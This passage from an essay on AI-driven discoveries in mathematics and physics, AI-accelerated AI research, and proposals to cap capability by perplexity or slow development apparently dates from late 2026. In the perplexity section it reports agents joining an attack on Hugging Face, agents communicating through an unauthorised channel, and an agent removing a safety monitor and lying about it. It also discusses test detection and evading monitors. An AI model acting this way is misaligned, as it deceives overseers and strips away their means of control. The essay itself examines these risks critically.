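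Newcomers can gain too, at least if they have access to the best models. David Turturian, who had recently finished his studies at MIT, worked at Physical Superintelligence, a start-up with early access to Claude Fable 5.2. UA.News' *AI at PSI helped solve an 18-year quantum computing problem* reports that he used the model to prove a conjecture that Aaronson and Andris Ambainis posed in 2009. In *Aaronson-Ambainis Conjecture proved! (By AI, of course)* (2026), Aaronson explains that the result rules out a kind of quantum speed-up that most experts already doubted. He accepts the proof without fully understanding it, and the start-up asked leading specialists to explain it.

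### Theoretical physics

A physicist's calculation can be as definite as a proof, but a physical theory also has to describe the universe we live in. AI has been much more successful at calculations than at theories.

In early 2026 Andrew Strominger, a physicist at Harvard, brought OpenAI a problem about gluons, the particles that help hold atomic nuclei together. He chose a problem that he could state clearly but that earlier efforts had failed to solve. GPT-5.2 Pro proposed an answer, and an internal OpenAI model proved it after running for 12 hours. Strominger and his colleagues then spent a week checking the calculations by hand and writing them up, according to the Harvard Gazette's *Can a chatbot be a co-author?* (2026).

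OpenAI's proof that Yang–Mills theory exists was a far bigger task of the same kind. The model had a written proof by 9 September and finished the Lean version on 16 October, according to the announcement quoted in Peter Woit's *Secret Unified Physics Slop*. In Head Topics' *Leading Physicists Reject OpenAI's Yang-Mills Claim*, Vishnu Jejjala, a physicist at the University of the Witwatersrand, points out that the theory was already known, a strategy existed, and a computer could check the answer line by line.

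That strategy came from people, above all Tadeusz Balaban. Michael Douglas, David Gross and the other physicists on the review committee accepted the proof but complained that it did not properly credit the earlier human work behind it. Inadequate credit gives young physicists, like young mathematicians, less reason to start a difficult programme that a company's model might finish.

Woit's objection that the proof does not solve half of the prize problem depends on what "exists" means. Physicists approximate the theory on a grid of points and then make the grid finer. In a weak sense, the theory exists if some of these approximations converge to a limit, even if others converge to a different one. For example, in the sequence 1, −1, 1, −1, …, every second term is 1, so those terms have a limit, but the terms in between have the limit −1. In *The Yang-Mills Publicity Stunt*, Woit quotes the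 official description of the problem, under which this kind of existence does not count unless the proof also establishes further properties of the limit. He thinks OpenAI's proof does not do so, while the committee judged that it had solved the first half.

Edward Witten called the proof a very important milestone but told Mint that it was unlikely to change how physicists work. Solving the second half of the problem could change that, because it may show why quarks bind together into protons and neutrons. Witten guesses that a solution is still far off, because AI would have no earlier programme like Balaban's to build on.

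AI has done worse where physicists have not agreed on what to prove. Physicists describe gravity with general relativity and the other forces with quantum theory, and nobody has combined the two in a way that experiments confirm. On 25 November Venkatesa Chandrasekaran, a physicist at OpenAI, posted *An algebraic quantization of gravity from the null cone* (2026). He had worked on it with GPT-6 Astra for months, using about 400 million tokens, according to Exame's *Pesquisador da OpenAI usa GPT-6 Astra para propor teoria da gravidade quântica* (2026). The paper gives a finite answer for the creation and annihilation of two gravitons, the hypothetical particles of gravity, where the usual approximation gives infinity. It also recovers a known formula for the entropy of black holes.

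Jonathan Oppenheim, a physicist who works on a rival theory, replied a day later in *Has AI come for quantum gravity?* (2026) that the paper "doesn't even come close" to establishing a quantum theory of gravity. He objects partly to the method, which starts from general relativity and turns its quantities into quantum ones. The order in which position and momentum are multiplied matters in quantum theory but not in ordinary arithmetic, so the same classical formula can lead to several quantum theories, and mathematics alone cannot determine which one nature follows. Oppenheim also says the argument about black holes is circular, because it relies on a proof that a region of space has a finite number of independent states, and that proof assumes its conclusion.

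Oppenheim had a group of Claude agents list the known obstacles to this approach and check the paper against each. Of the 21 they found, the paper solved one minor obstacle, sidestepped seven, used assumptions to get past six and did not mention the other seven. Oppenheim has not checked all of the agents' work, but he knows the subject well enough to be confident that the paper has not established its claims. Rzeczpospolita's *Naukowcy łamali sobie głowę niemal 100 lat* (2026) reports that another physicist, Nirmalya Kajuri, was impressed by the volume of calculation, which would once have taken years.

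Since physics has nothing like Lean, Oppenheim suggests three quick tests for any new theory of quantum gravity. It should produce the right black hole entropy by counting states, have the same symmetry as general relativity, and reduce to general relativity on large scales. A theory could pass all three and still be wrong. Science 2.0's *AI Cannot "Solve" Quantum Gravity Or All Of Physics* (2026) cites the 1919 eclipse, when astronomers tested general relativity's prediction that the Sun would bend starlight by twice the Newtonian amount. Nobody can easily reach the energies at which the effects of quantum gravity would appear. Kevin Goldstein, a colleague of Jejjala's, expects the best theoretical physicists to be machines within five years, but thinks a unified theory is highly unlikely soon because the experiments are missing.

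Chandrasekaran says the scientist's job is to choose the question, set the physical assumptions and judge whether an answer matters. His own paper failed mainly on the physical assumptions, which he assigns to scientists rather than to AI.

### AI research

AI researchers can test many of their ideas on a computer, which is slower than checking a proof but much quicker than growing cells. Some of the first AI scientists therefore worked on AI. Sakana AI's system, the AI Scientist, runs machine-learning experiments and writes papers about them. IO+'s *Three major breakthroughs that AI helped make possible* (2026) reports that in an independent evaluation, 42% of its experiments failed because of coding errors. One of its manuscripts nevertheless scored above the average acceptance threshold at a workshop of ICLR, a leading machine-learning conference. These results date from 2025, and current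 models write much better code.

If AI scientists become good enough at AI research, they could improve their own successors. The mathematician I. J. Good argued in 1965 that the first ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention people needed to make. Recursive self-improvement would work like this:

1. A model suggests changes to the way developers train AI.
2. It writes the code and tests the changes on small models.
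3. It chooses the changes that seem to work.
4. The company trains a large new model with them.
5. The new model starts again at the first step and does the work faster or better.

Suppose the first round takes 12 months and each new model does the work 1.5 times as fast as the last. The rounds then take 12 months, 8 months, 5.3 months and so on, and any number of them would fit into three years. If 3 of the first 12 months go on a training run that smarter models cannot shorten, the rounds instead take 12, 9, 7 months and so on. They never take less than 3 months, so progress would still be very fast but could not speed up without limit.

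Limited computing power can therefore interrupt the cycle at the fourth step. The third step needs good judgement, because small experiments and test scores don't reliably show which changes will improve a full-sized model.

The best outside evidence of how much AI is speeding up AI research comes from METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, which spent 11 weeks studying Anthropic's internal data and interviewing staff. In November 2026 it estimated that Anthropic's benchmark scores had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (range 1.5 to 2.8), according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain this, and attributed most of the acceleration to AI. People still control the research and mostly use the models as assistants.

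Staff with access to Anthropic's most capable internal model said in informal polls that they were about 12 times as productive as they would be without AI. They may be overestimating, but the gap between 12 and 1.9 could also come from work that AI does not speed up. Suppose a project takes 100 days and AI does 52 days of the work 12 times as fast. Those 52 days shrink to a little over 4, the other 48 stay the same, and the project goes 1.9 times as fast. Even if AI did its share instantly, the project would go only about 2.1 times as fast, unless AI took over some of the other 48 days of work.

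METR did not see significant bottlenecks that would prevent further progress, which suggests that AI is taking over those days too. Outsiders cannot check this because Anthropic removed the analysis of bottlenecks from the published report, as Mowshowitz notes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, defended the cuts by saying the details could help others go faster, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He also cited METR's conclusion that AI cannot yet make the most important contributions to training on its own.

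On 10 November the AI Futures Project, the forecasters who wrote the scenario *AI 2027*, moved its forecasts much earlier in its *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (2026). Its main evidence was an estimate that AI is already speeding up research at one company. All the forecasters now think that AI able to replace the best human AI researchers will probably arrive in 2027, unless people deliberately slow its development. They give a 35% to 65% chance that AI will beat top experts at virtually every task before 2028.

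OpenAI's goal is slightly later, and it says it is making strong progress towards an AI researcher by March 2028. In May 2025 its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, had expected only "substantial progress" in autonomous research by the end of the decade, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki says there is evidence that AI models discover novel insights*. Forecasters outside the companies have also been too cautious. Mowshowitz recalls that Ryan Greenblatt, who studies AI risk, had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year.

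Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan expect less dramatic change. *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (2026), published on the same day as the AI Futures forecast, describes a "growing chasm" between AI's abilities on tasks with verifiable answers and on open-ended tasks. They take seriously the prospect that AI will automate AI research, but do not assume that this leads to superintelligence. They expect the speed at which AI changes the world to depend more on people and organisations than on the models' abilities.

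METR's findings fit their view better than the headline suggests. Chan and Huamani report in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* that the doubling applies to "well specified tasks", the kind of work AI already does best. An AI researcher also has to decide which experiment deserves a month of a company's computing power, and benchmarks measure little of that ability. But much AI research is well specified, so progress could keep accelerating even if a large gap remains. Yudkowsky's argument about tests depends only on the part of the research that can be checked.

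Klainerman doubts that AI will enter a cycle of self-improvement, though he grants that AI systems have improved parts of their own machinery. The Darwin Gödel Machine, for example, repeatedly rewrites its own coding software and tests the changes on programming benchmarks, and AlphaEvolve has improved algorithms used to train the language model it runs on. He compares these improvements to the work of biologists who can make many of the components of a cell but cannot assemble them into a living one. For the foreseeable future, he expects major improvements that need new ideas to come from people. Even if he is right, AI research could still speed up a great deal, because the acceleration that METR measured happened with people in charge.

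For now, human AI researchers choose research directions, decide which results to believe, and work out what the tests fail to measure. They have less reason than mathematicians to expect to keep this work, since their employers are openly trying to automate it.

### Laboratory science

Laboratory experiments often take longer than the thinking behind them. If a biology project takes 10 weeks of reading, planning and analysis and 40 weeks of experiments, AI that did everything but the experiments instantly would save only a fifth of the time. Robots can run many experiments at once, but they cannot make cells divide faster or finish a five-year drug trial in one year.

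Better reasoning can help more by reducing the number of experiments needed. Suppose one of 1,000 compounds kills a certain bacterium. Testing them individually could take almost 1,000 tests. If a researcher instead tests half of them mixed together, then half of whichever group contains the effective one, and so on, ten tests are enough, because halving 1,000 ten times leaves about one.

This works only if the compounds do not interfere with one another. Klainerman mentions an experiment on making lipids, the molecules that form cell membranes, in which adding another compound sharply reduced the yield. A scientist who knows the literature may foresee some problems like this, and an AI scientist may foresee more, but somebody still has to test an unfamiliar mixture.

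Physical Superintelligence, the company where Turturian proved the Aaronson–Ambainis conjecture, hopes to turn breakthroughs in physics into technology. Its chief executive, Matt Pines, accepts that researchers must confirm computed results in physics by experiment, and the company is looking for the most efficient way to do so. Meanwhile it earns money by using its tools to model heat, noise, electricity and water in data centres.

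Some questions need no new experiment because the evidence already exists and nobody has put it together. The historian Mark Humphries used GPT-6.2 Astra to identify who drew an unsigned 1808 sketchbook, now at Yale, that shows a journey from Montreal to Fort William. The model named a French aristocrat and found a reference to his travel journal in a 2014 dissertation. According to IO+, Humphries then confirmed the match by comparing the handwriting and the descriptions of the journey. AI may therefore make discoveries in history sooner than in biology.

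If AI produces far more plausible hypotheses than laboratories can test, people who can run good experiments will become more valuable. Laboratory scientists' jobs are therefore probably safer than theorists' jobs. But experimenters may still lose some of the work they enjoy most if AI scientists come up with the ideas and people mainly carry out the tests.

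## Should the mathematical ability of AI be limited, and could it be?

A few AI companies have decided, mostly by themselves, how good at mathematics their models should become. Some mathematicians want to limit that ability in the hope of protecting their profession and the understanding it produces. People who fear losing control of AI want to stop it from improving itself, and they see mathematical ability mainly as a sign of how close AI is to doing so. The mildest proposals rely on restraint by mathematicians who sign the Leiden Declaration or by companies that withhold a dangerous discovery in cryptography, while stronger proposals would change which models exist.

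### Refusing to help

Tasmin, a doctoral student at the California Institute of Technology, was shocked and then angry when OpenAI announced on 1 August 2026 that its model had found a non-sofic group. In *Mathematicians need to act*, Tasmin urged colleagues not to work for AI companies, even as interns or unpaid checkers of proofs, and to refuse free subscriptions and research partnerships. Tasmin also says that mathematicians who use language models should publish their chat logs, and considers it unethical to ask a model to prove a new theorem until the profession has firmer rules about what counts as a contribution.

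The argument is that mathematicians have bargaining power because AI companies need them to check and explain proofs and to lend prestige. Mathematicians can say no because they have unusual freedom in how they work and do not have to pursue profits. By contrast, a software engineer friend of Tasmin's says he could not keep his job if he stopped using ChatGPT.

If AI speeds up mathematics, refusing to use it slows mathematics down, and that might be wrong. Tasmin answers with three cases from Marcel Goh, a doctoral student at McGill University:

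- A doctor has an AI tool that makes it possible to diagnose twice as many patients a day, with diagnoses that are right 50% more often.
- An office worker, whose job is not a matter of life and death, has a tool that doubles the value of a day's work for the same effort.
- An artist with a commission to make pictures for a website could use AI to do a week's work in a day.

Goh thinks the doctor would be wrong not to use AI, but that the cases of the office worker and the artist are much less clear. Tasmin agrees, and thinks most pure mathematicians are like those two, because their work rarely affects anyone except other mathematicians. Someone whose algorithm might make quantum computers easier to build could be closer to the doctor.

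The cases are a good argument against the view that all mathematicians must use AI. Nobody can tell in advance which theorems will have practical uses. The theorems behind compressed sensing, for example, ended up helping to shorten patients' scans. But a benefit that may arrive decades later creates a much weaker duty than a patient's immediate need does.

The cases do not show that using AI is wrong. Tasmin's argument for that relies on the harm to colleagues. If two mathematicians are working on the same problem and one finishes first by hand, the other has no complaint. Tasmin thinks mathematicians should avoid using a model to finish first, but admits to having no moral theory that explains the difference. Cost may explain some of it. One of the essay's examples is a half-finished proof that would take another person three to six months, and Tasmin estimates that a model might finish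 it for about $200 of computing. A mathematician can live with a few rivals who are willing to do months of work, but not with the many more who could compete at that price.

A boycott would not have stopped the Riemann proof, because the statement of the hypothesis was already in Mathlib and anyone can run the programs that check the proof. It might have mattered more for Yang–Mills, because outside physicists discovered that the formal theorem was at first too weak. But companies can hire experts, and Alpöge, Tsimerman and Ryu already work for them. A boycott would also damage human understanding, which Tasmin values most, because the specialists who refused to read AI proofs would be the people best able to explain them.

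Tasmin would let mathematicians decide together whether to use AI. If 60% of the people in a field wanted to use it on their most famous problem, they could, much as astronomers pool their money for a telescope. Such a vote would not bind OpenAI, whose own staff chose the 4,000 problems for the October release.

Mathematicians who refuse to use AI on their own also put themselves at a disadvantage, since a colleague who uses it can publish more and get the job. Weinreich, whom Boaz Barak quotes in Windows on Theory, calls for "total opposition to artificial mathematics" and wants departments to offset this disadvantage with policies against AI in student work, posts reserved for mathematicians who avoid it, and extra credit for AI-free papers in promotions. Departments could adopt these rules quickly but would struggle to enforce them, because a finished paper does not show how its author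 found the proof.

Barak replies that many of the greatest mathematicians, including Archimedes, Newton and Gauss, cared about applications, and that people who care about applications cannot ignore a result just because AI helped to find it. He also wonders whether an AI-free paper could cite a theorem that AI had helped to prove. If it could not, and AI helped to prove the Riemann hypothesis, Weinreich's mathematicians would have to keep treating it as an assumption after everyone else had accepted it as proved.

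Barak adds that chess is thriving, so a complete rejection of AI looks unwise even for people who do mathematics as a hobby or a sport. Departments could follow the practice in chess by letting students train with AI but examining them without it.

Baker thinks a debate about whether AI is good or bad for mathematics misses the point, because the world is not going back to a time before language models. He compares AI with nuclear weapons, which exist whether or not people like them, so the important thing is to prevent anyone from destroying civilisation with them. This is a strong reply to Weinreich but a weaker one to people who want to limit future models, because the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to cap their nuclear weapons and stop testing them in the atmosphere, even though they never abolished them.

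### Building tools instead of successors

Klainerman is happy for mathematicians to use AI as long as researchers set the goals, judge the results and take responsibility for them. He objects to AI companies racing to build machines that surpass humans in every intellectual capacity while warning that people may lose control of AI. In his view, the fear that a superintelligent system will escape human control arises from the ambition to build one. He wants the companies to build powerful tools for science, medicine and industry instead.

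Mathematicians would lose very little under his proposal, since they could keep a model that finishes their proofs, but the companies would have to give up the goal they are competing to reach. Klainerman suggests that scientists set standards of verification, attribution and openness, and refuse to work with companies that break them. That might improve how companies treat mathematicians, but it would give scientists little influence over what a company builds for its own use.

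It is also hard to tell a tool from a successor. Claude was a tool when Alpöge used it to prove the Riemann hypothesis, but Anthropic's staff also use Claude to help develop later models, and there a similar program is helping to make its own successor. The difference lies in how people use the model and how much they leave to it, which outsiders cannot easily see. Klainerman can leave the line vague because he doubts that AI can sustain its own improvement, but anyone who thinks it can needs a line that an inspector could check.

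### A limit that companies could measure

Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, proposed such a measure on 22 November 2026. He argues in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026) that modern AI gets its intelligence mostly from one simple process, training a program to predict text. Other methods, such as reinforcement learning, mostly make use of what that process has produced. He therefore wants companies to compare how well their models predict text at the end of pre-training.

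The measure is called perplexity. Suppose a text has three tokens, and the model gives the correct token a probability of 1/2, then 1/4, then 1/8 just before each one appears. The formula in Lambert's *Perplexity of a probability distribution* starts by multiplying these to get 1/64. Inverting that gives 64, and its cube root (because there are three tokens) is 4. A perplexity of 4 means the model was, on average, as unsure as someone choosing between four equally likely options. Better models have a lower perplexity. Researchers usually quote its logarithm, also called the loss, which is about 1.39 for this text.

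OpenAI tests its models on samples of its own computer code that they have not seen in training. Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Calls For Common AI Safety Limits* summarises what Pachocki says happened at each level. The middle column of this table converts each score into the average probability that the model gave to the correct token, assuming that OpenAI uses natural logarithms and averaging by multiplication, as in the example:

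| Log-perplexity | Average probability of the correct token | Abilities OpenAI reports |
|---|---|---|
| 0.99 (GPT-3.5) | 37% | Fluent conversation |
| 0.91 (GPT-4) | 40% | Useful step-by-step reasoning |
| Below 0.8 | About 45% or more | Major advances in cybersecurity and mathematics |
| 0.76 | 47% | Answers to long-standing open problems |
| 0.68 to 0.70 | About 50% | New abilities that OpenAI expects but cannot name |

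A rise from 40% to 47% looks small compared with the change in what the models could do. OpenAI had been giving its models open mathematical problems for more than a year. Pachocki says that after it upgraded to a model at about 0.76, the answers arrived one after another in a single message thread. OpenAI was also improving its reinforcement learning, so better prediction does not explain all of the improvement. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, notes that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 had similar scores although they came out almost three years apart. Nearly all of OpenAI's progress from 2023 to late 2025, including its Olympiad gold medal, therefore came from later stages of training.

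Pachocki expects AI to help find simple ideas for better pre-training that people have overlooked. He thinks this could lead to many advances "as soon as 2027", coming faster than people can learn to supervise the resulting models. Developers now look for misbehaviour partly by reading the reasoning a model writes out before it answers, and he expects current methods of checking to get worse. His company, OpenAI, has had several warnings. Exame's *Cientista-chefe da OpenAI propõe limite até IA ser mais segura* (2026) reports that about 700 of the company's agents took part in the July attack on Hugging Face, and that some 1,200 had communicated through an unauthorised channel. In October OpenAI said that a GPT-6 Astra agent had removed a safety monitor from some code and lied about it, according to The Vanguard USA's *OpenAI's Pachocki Proposes Perplexity as AI Safety Metric* (2026).

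In *An Alien Mind* (September 2026), Pachocki asked for stronger safeguards and international coordination. In November he proposed "common limits, based on perplexity and other measurements". Developers would promise not to cross a limit until they had reached a definite milestone in understanding and monitoring AI. His example is a successor to the present method of reading a model's reasoning.

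The Straits Times' *OpenAI chief scientist urges industry limits on AI development* reports that OpenAI's chief scientist did not say what the first limit should be or when it might start. He expects new abilities between 0.68 and 0.70, but he has not proposed that range as the ceiling. The published summaries also leave open who would check a company's figures, how anyone would decide that it had reached the milestone, and what would happen if it broke its promise.

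Even a clearly defined limit would be hard to set at the right level. Yudkowsky commented on the data that nobody had predicted which abilities would appear at which score. If companies had agreed on a limit of 0.8 in 2025, they would probably have prevented most of the year's big mathematical results, but nobody could have known that at the time.

They may also have little time to choose. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) studies the figures for METR, the non-profit that also examined Anthropic. OpenAI's score fell by about 0.022 a year until early 2026 and then by about 0.156 a year, seven times as fast. A model at 0.76 would take more than three years to reach 0.69 at the old rate and less than six months at the new one. The philosopher Toby Ord worries that the curve's shape is an artefact of the measurements. Mowshowitz doubts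 this, though OpenAI admits that its test uses only a small amount of text.

Anthropic replied on 4 December. Its chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, published the company's own curve and said he was eager to work on shared measures. But Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, objects that the loss takes no account of reinforcement learning. IT之家's *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议* gives his comparison of four OpenAI models, using Anthropic's in-house version of the Epoch Capabilities Index:

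| Model | Loss after pre-training | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

A limit of 0.89 would have blocked GPT-4.5 and allowed o3, which was more capable. Kaplan also fears that a limit on pre-training would push companies to rely more on reinforcement learning, in which a badly designed reward can teach a model to maximize its score. In Anthropic's tests, larger models behaved slightly better, with the misalignment score falling from 3.19 for the small Haiku 5.5 to 2.67 for Fable 5.2. But Kaplan warns that models have also become better at detecting tests, so part of the improvement may not be real.

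A company could also make its model look weaker, and so stay within the limit, by using longer tokens, which raise perplexity. Suppose a model gives the word "the" a probability of 1/8. If the whole word is one token, the perplexity is 8. If each letter is a token with probability 1/2, the word still has a probability of 1/8, but the perplexity is 2. Regulators could prevent this by measuring perplexity per letter, which gives 2 in both cases. They would also need to test every model on the same text, because companies currently use different ones and OpenAI's consists of private code.

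Kaplan prefers a combination of measures in which companies test finished models, test directly how well they evade monitoring, track how much AI speeds up research, and let outside auditors work on their premises. Companies would also wait before using a new model to develop its successor. This waiting period comes close to the line that Klainerman wants between tools and successors, and an auditor could check that companies observe it.

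Auditors can only inspect companies that let them in. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI reveals internal pretraining metrics, wants an AI speed limit* raises the question of whether rivals will accept a common limit, particularly the developers of open-weight models, which anyone can download and train further. If they refuse, a voluntary limit will restrict only the companies that were already willing to be careful.

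### Slowing down or stopping

On the day OpenAI announced its Navier–Stokes proof, Jacob Coxon, a safety researcher who had worked at OpenAI, resigned from Anthropic. He said the two companies were "gambling with our lives" and put the chance that AI could kill everyone within a decade at more than 10%. Klainerman reports that Coxon's posts received more than 170 million views within days.

Evan Hubinger, Anthropic's head of alignment, also put the risk above 10% within a decade. Marcus Williams of OpenAI reportedly put it at 70% within three years if nobody regulated or slowed AI. Klainerman considers the fear of extinction widely exaggerated, and these numbers do not come from a calculation that others can check. But the people who gave them work closely with the strongest models, and forecasters have mostly underestimated AI.

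Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for a slowdown too. His plan to "pace the frontier" includes common safety standards and limits on how fast AI may advance unchecked. He believes good choices by developers and governments can make the risks very small. Mowshowitz, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, objects that Anthropic is still racing towards superintelligence to set an example of responsible behaviour, and that this makes its rivals race as well.

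Companies that agree to slow down may break antitrust law, which generally forbids competitors from agreeing to limit what they offer. Amodei asked the US government for a narrow exemption so that companies could discuss safety, while Altman said that safety work need not wait for one. On 18 September chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, claiming that their leaders' public support for a slowdown was itself an illegal agreement, the Associated Press reported that month. Most of the antitrust experts consulted by the US Chamber of Commerce for its November publication *AI & Antitrust* opposed a formal exemption but wanted regulators to give guidance. Pachocki's limits could raise the same problem. Kaplan says each company could adopt them individually, which would be safer legally but would leave each company free to drop them.

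If the government set the limit, companies would not need to agree with one another. The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft in the US Congress with one Republican backer, would let officials restrict how fast AI capabilities grow and would put government evaluators inside AI companies. Most of its measures would start 18 months after it passed, according to Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (December 2026). If Congress passed it in January 2027, they would start in July 2028, four months after the date by which OpenAI hopes to have an AI researcher. President Trump opposes broad restrictions, but the Democrats' victories in the midterm elections may lead to new attempts at legislation.

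The strongest proposal is the *Statement on Superintelligence*, which the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on the dangers of AI, published in October 2025. It calls for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that this can be done safely and the public strongly supports it. Its signatories include Yoshua Bengio. The institute uses "superintelligence" to mean AI that significantly outperforms all humans at essentially all cognitive tasks, so the ban would not cover an AI that was superhuman only at mathematics, or most of the tools that Klainerman wants.

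Mowshowitz reaches a similar position in *Being Against Handoverism*. He thinks every alternative he knows to letting AI systems take charge is at least as bad, except not building superintelligent AI. He also describes Barak's plan for people to keep control using monitoring and well-aligned AI. Barak says that the world is not on course for this and would need a cap on the rate of progress, but he does not know a good way to set or implement one.

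Nobody has solved that problem for a ban either. Governments would have to inspect every organisation able to train a very large model, including in countries that had not agreed to the ban, and a ban that only careful developers obeyed would put careless ones ahead. Some developers might welcome a ban that applied to everyone. The writer Ruxandra Teslo told The New York Times that some of them want an outside force to stop them because they feel they cannot stop alone.

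### Could mathematics alone be limited?

A mathematician who wants to protect a field from too many AI proofs has no reason to stop AI from writing software or reading medical scans. The simplest way to limit only mathematics would be to leave it out of a model's training. But when Yang's team trained a small model on science, logic or puzzles, its mathematics score rose by at least 18 points each time. Removing mathematical exercises would probably make a model somewhat weaker at mathematics and less useful to engineers and physicists who need calculations.

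A company could instead train a model to refuse mathematical research, as models now refuse to help with weapons, but it would be hard to decide which requests to refuse. Suppose a programmer asks whether a short program always stops. The program takes a positive whole number, halves it if it is even, triples it and adds one if it is odd, and repeats until it reaches 1. The programmer's question is the Collatz conjecture, a famous problem from the 1930s, though it looks like an ordinary question about software. Refusing all such questions would make the model useless for checking programs.

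Companies could also ration computing power. A rule against using thousands of copies of a model on one theorem would have prevented OpenAI's Navier–Stokes effort, which used about 10,000, but not most of the October release, since the average result took about as much computing as three hours of ChatGPT Pro.

The easiest thing to limit is the rate of publication. OpenAI could have released the 372 families of October papers at about 31 a month for a year, without anyone's permission, which would have given specialists more time to read them. But a doctoral student who did not know what the company was holding back might then have spent a year on a problem it had already solved. Publishing a list of the solved problems without their proofs would prevent this, but it would also cause much of the discouragement that slower publication was supposed to prevent.

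None of these measures would reassure Coxon, who worries about what general models could do outside mathematics. People who share his worry would find it more useful to keep the mathematical ability and remove the others, as in a confined prover. To limit superhuman mathematics itself, governments would probably have to limit the general models that produce it, which would also leave everyone who uses those models for other purposes worse off.

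### When a delay would be worth its cost

A simple model makes it easier to see where people disagree. It is only an illustration, and the numbers are invented. Delaying more capable AI pays if

*r* × *L* > *B* × *T*

where *r* is how much the delay reduces the probability of a catastrophe, *L* is the loss if the catastrophe happens, *B* is the yearly benefit of the AI, and *T* is the number of years lost. Suppose the catastrophe would cost as much as 1,000 years of benefits, and the delay lasts five years. The right side is five years of benefits, so the delay pays if it reduces the risk by more than half a percentage point. A fall from 10% to 9% would be worth ten years of benefits and would easily justify the delay. A fall from 0.2% to 0.1% would be worth only one year and would not.

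People who think like Coxon or Yudkowsky assign a very large value to *L*, because they expect the catastrophe to kill everyone. They also think the risk is high enough for a delay to reduce it substantially. Klainerman disputes the risk. If AI is not about to escape human control, a delay would barely reduce the risk, so *r* is close to zero however terrible the catastrophe would be.

Barak's difficulty also concerns *r*, but for a different reason. Someone can believe that the risk is high and still expect a delay to achieve little because nobody knows how to enforce it. If careful companies stop and careless ones continue, *r* could even be negative. Pachocki's milestone is an attempt to increase *r*, since developers would have to improve their monitoring before continuing, instead of waiting for a date.

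Enthusiasts dispute *B*. Superhuman mathematics by itself may bring only modest benefits for years, because new theorems usually take a long time to become useful. But a limit on general models would also delay the tool that Goh's doctor ought to use, which would harm patients immediately. Mathematicians who agree with Tasmin think that *B* is smaller than it looks, and could be negative for their own field if AI drives away the people who understand mathematics. Making AI safer would not remove that harm, because it does not depend on a catastrophe.

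Shyam Sankar, an executive at the software company Palantir, rejects this kind of reasoning. Klainerman quotes his complaint that putting uncertain prophecies into an equation "does not turn them into scientific facts". Sankar is right that the model cannot determine the size of *r*, but deciding to carry on also depends on a guess about the risk, even if the guess is unstated.

The length of the delay, *T*, is also uncertain. The *Statement on Superintelligence* has no end date, and its conditions might take two years or fifty to meet. In the example, a fifty-year delay would have to reduce the risk by more than five percentage points to be worthwhile, ten times the reduction a five-year delay would need.
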